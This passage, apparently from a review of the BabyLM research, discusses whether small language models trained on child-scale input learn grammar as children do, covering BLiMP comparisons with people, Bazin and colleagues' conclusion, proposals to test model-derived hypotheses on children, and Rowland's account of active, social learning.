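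Bazin and colleagues set the bar for human-level performance at about 90% on minimal pairs, close to the individual adult score on BLiMP, and find that no model trained on 100 million words or less reaches it consistently. They defend the use of adult scores by citing evidence that children process syntax like adults by the age of five, after about 50 million words. The average child in the Denver recordings hears roughly half that by then, so the models may compare less favorably with children than Bazin and colleagues allow. Warstadt and Bowman had earlier compared models with people in each of BLiMP's 12 areas of grammar. Zhang and colleagues' models, trained on 100 million words, came within two points of people or beat them in at most two areas.

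The share of child-like text had no consistent effect on grammar scores. Bazin and colleagues reason that if a model worked as a child does, more realistic input should change how well it learns, even if the imitation is rough. They therefore conclude that infants and language models are computationally distinct.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. They acknowledge that linguists dispute how much children themselves depend on child-directed speech, and that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it. Their review also covers only syntax and leaves out the test of finishing sentences, on which models trained on conversation with children did far better than models trained on web pages. Their conclusion is safest for grammar tests like BLiMP, where neither the amount of speech nor its source has made much difference.

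Bazin and colleagues say that neither side of the larger dispute has been proved right. They criticise the psycholinguists and philosophers who cite BabyLM in support of the refutation claim, and say they do not attribute that claim to the competition's organisers.

### Using models to make predictions about people

Researchers can value small models without believing that they resemble children, because data-efficient training is useful for engineering either way and small models are cheap to experiment on. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity to train one at home costs about 36 cents. They were responding to a commentary that mentioned Google's order for nuclear reactors.

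A more ambitious use is to take hypotheses from models and test them on people. The model does not have to be a good copy of a child, because the experiment with people shows whether the hypothesis is right. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2021 study by Lakretz and colleagues as a success. Strategies the team found inside neural networks led to new and correct predictions about human performance.

Misra and Mahowald found that common constructions help a model accept phrases like "a beautiful five days." If the same constructions help children, those who hear them more often should accept such phrases earlier. Researchers could test this with recordings from children's homes and software that finds constructions in transcripts. A positive result would identify something in the input that matters, but it would not show that children learn as transformers do, since many kinds of learner would benefit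 from related examples.

Text-only models can't be used to test some hypotheses about how children learn language. Caroline Rowland and her colleagues proposed in 2025 that children learn actively and socially, by exploring things and drawing adults into talking about them. If that is why children need so few words, then the poor scores of small models are no evidence for innate grammar, because the models lack that experience. The account would also explain why rearranging transcripts has improved the models' grammar so little.

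Like the nativist view, however, Rowland's account still has to show that the ingredient it proposes works. Pictures and feedback have not yet raised models' grammar scores, but these tests were weak because the models could not choose what to look at or get anything by asking for it. Video from one child's head camera was enough for a network to learn the names of some things, but grammar is the harder case for Rowland's account.
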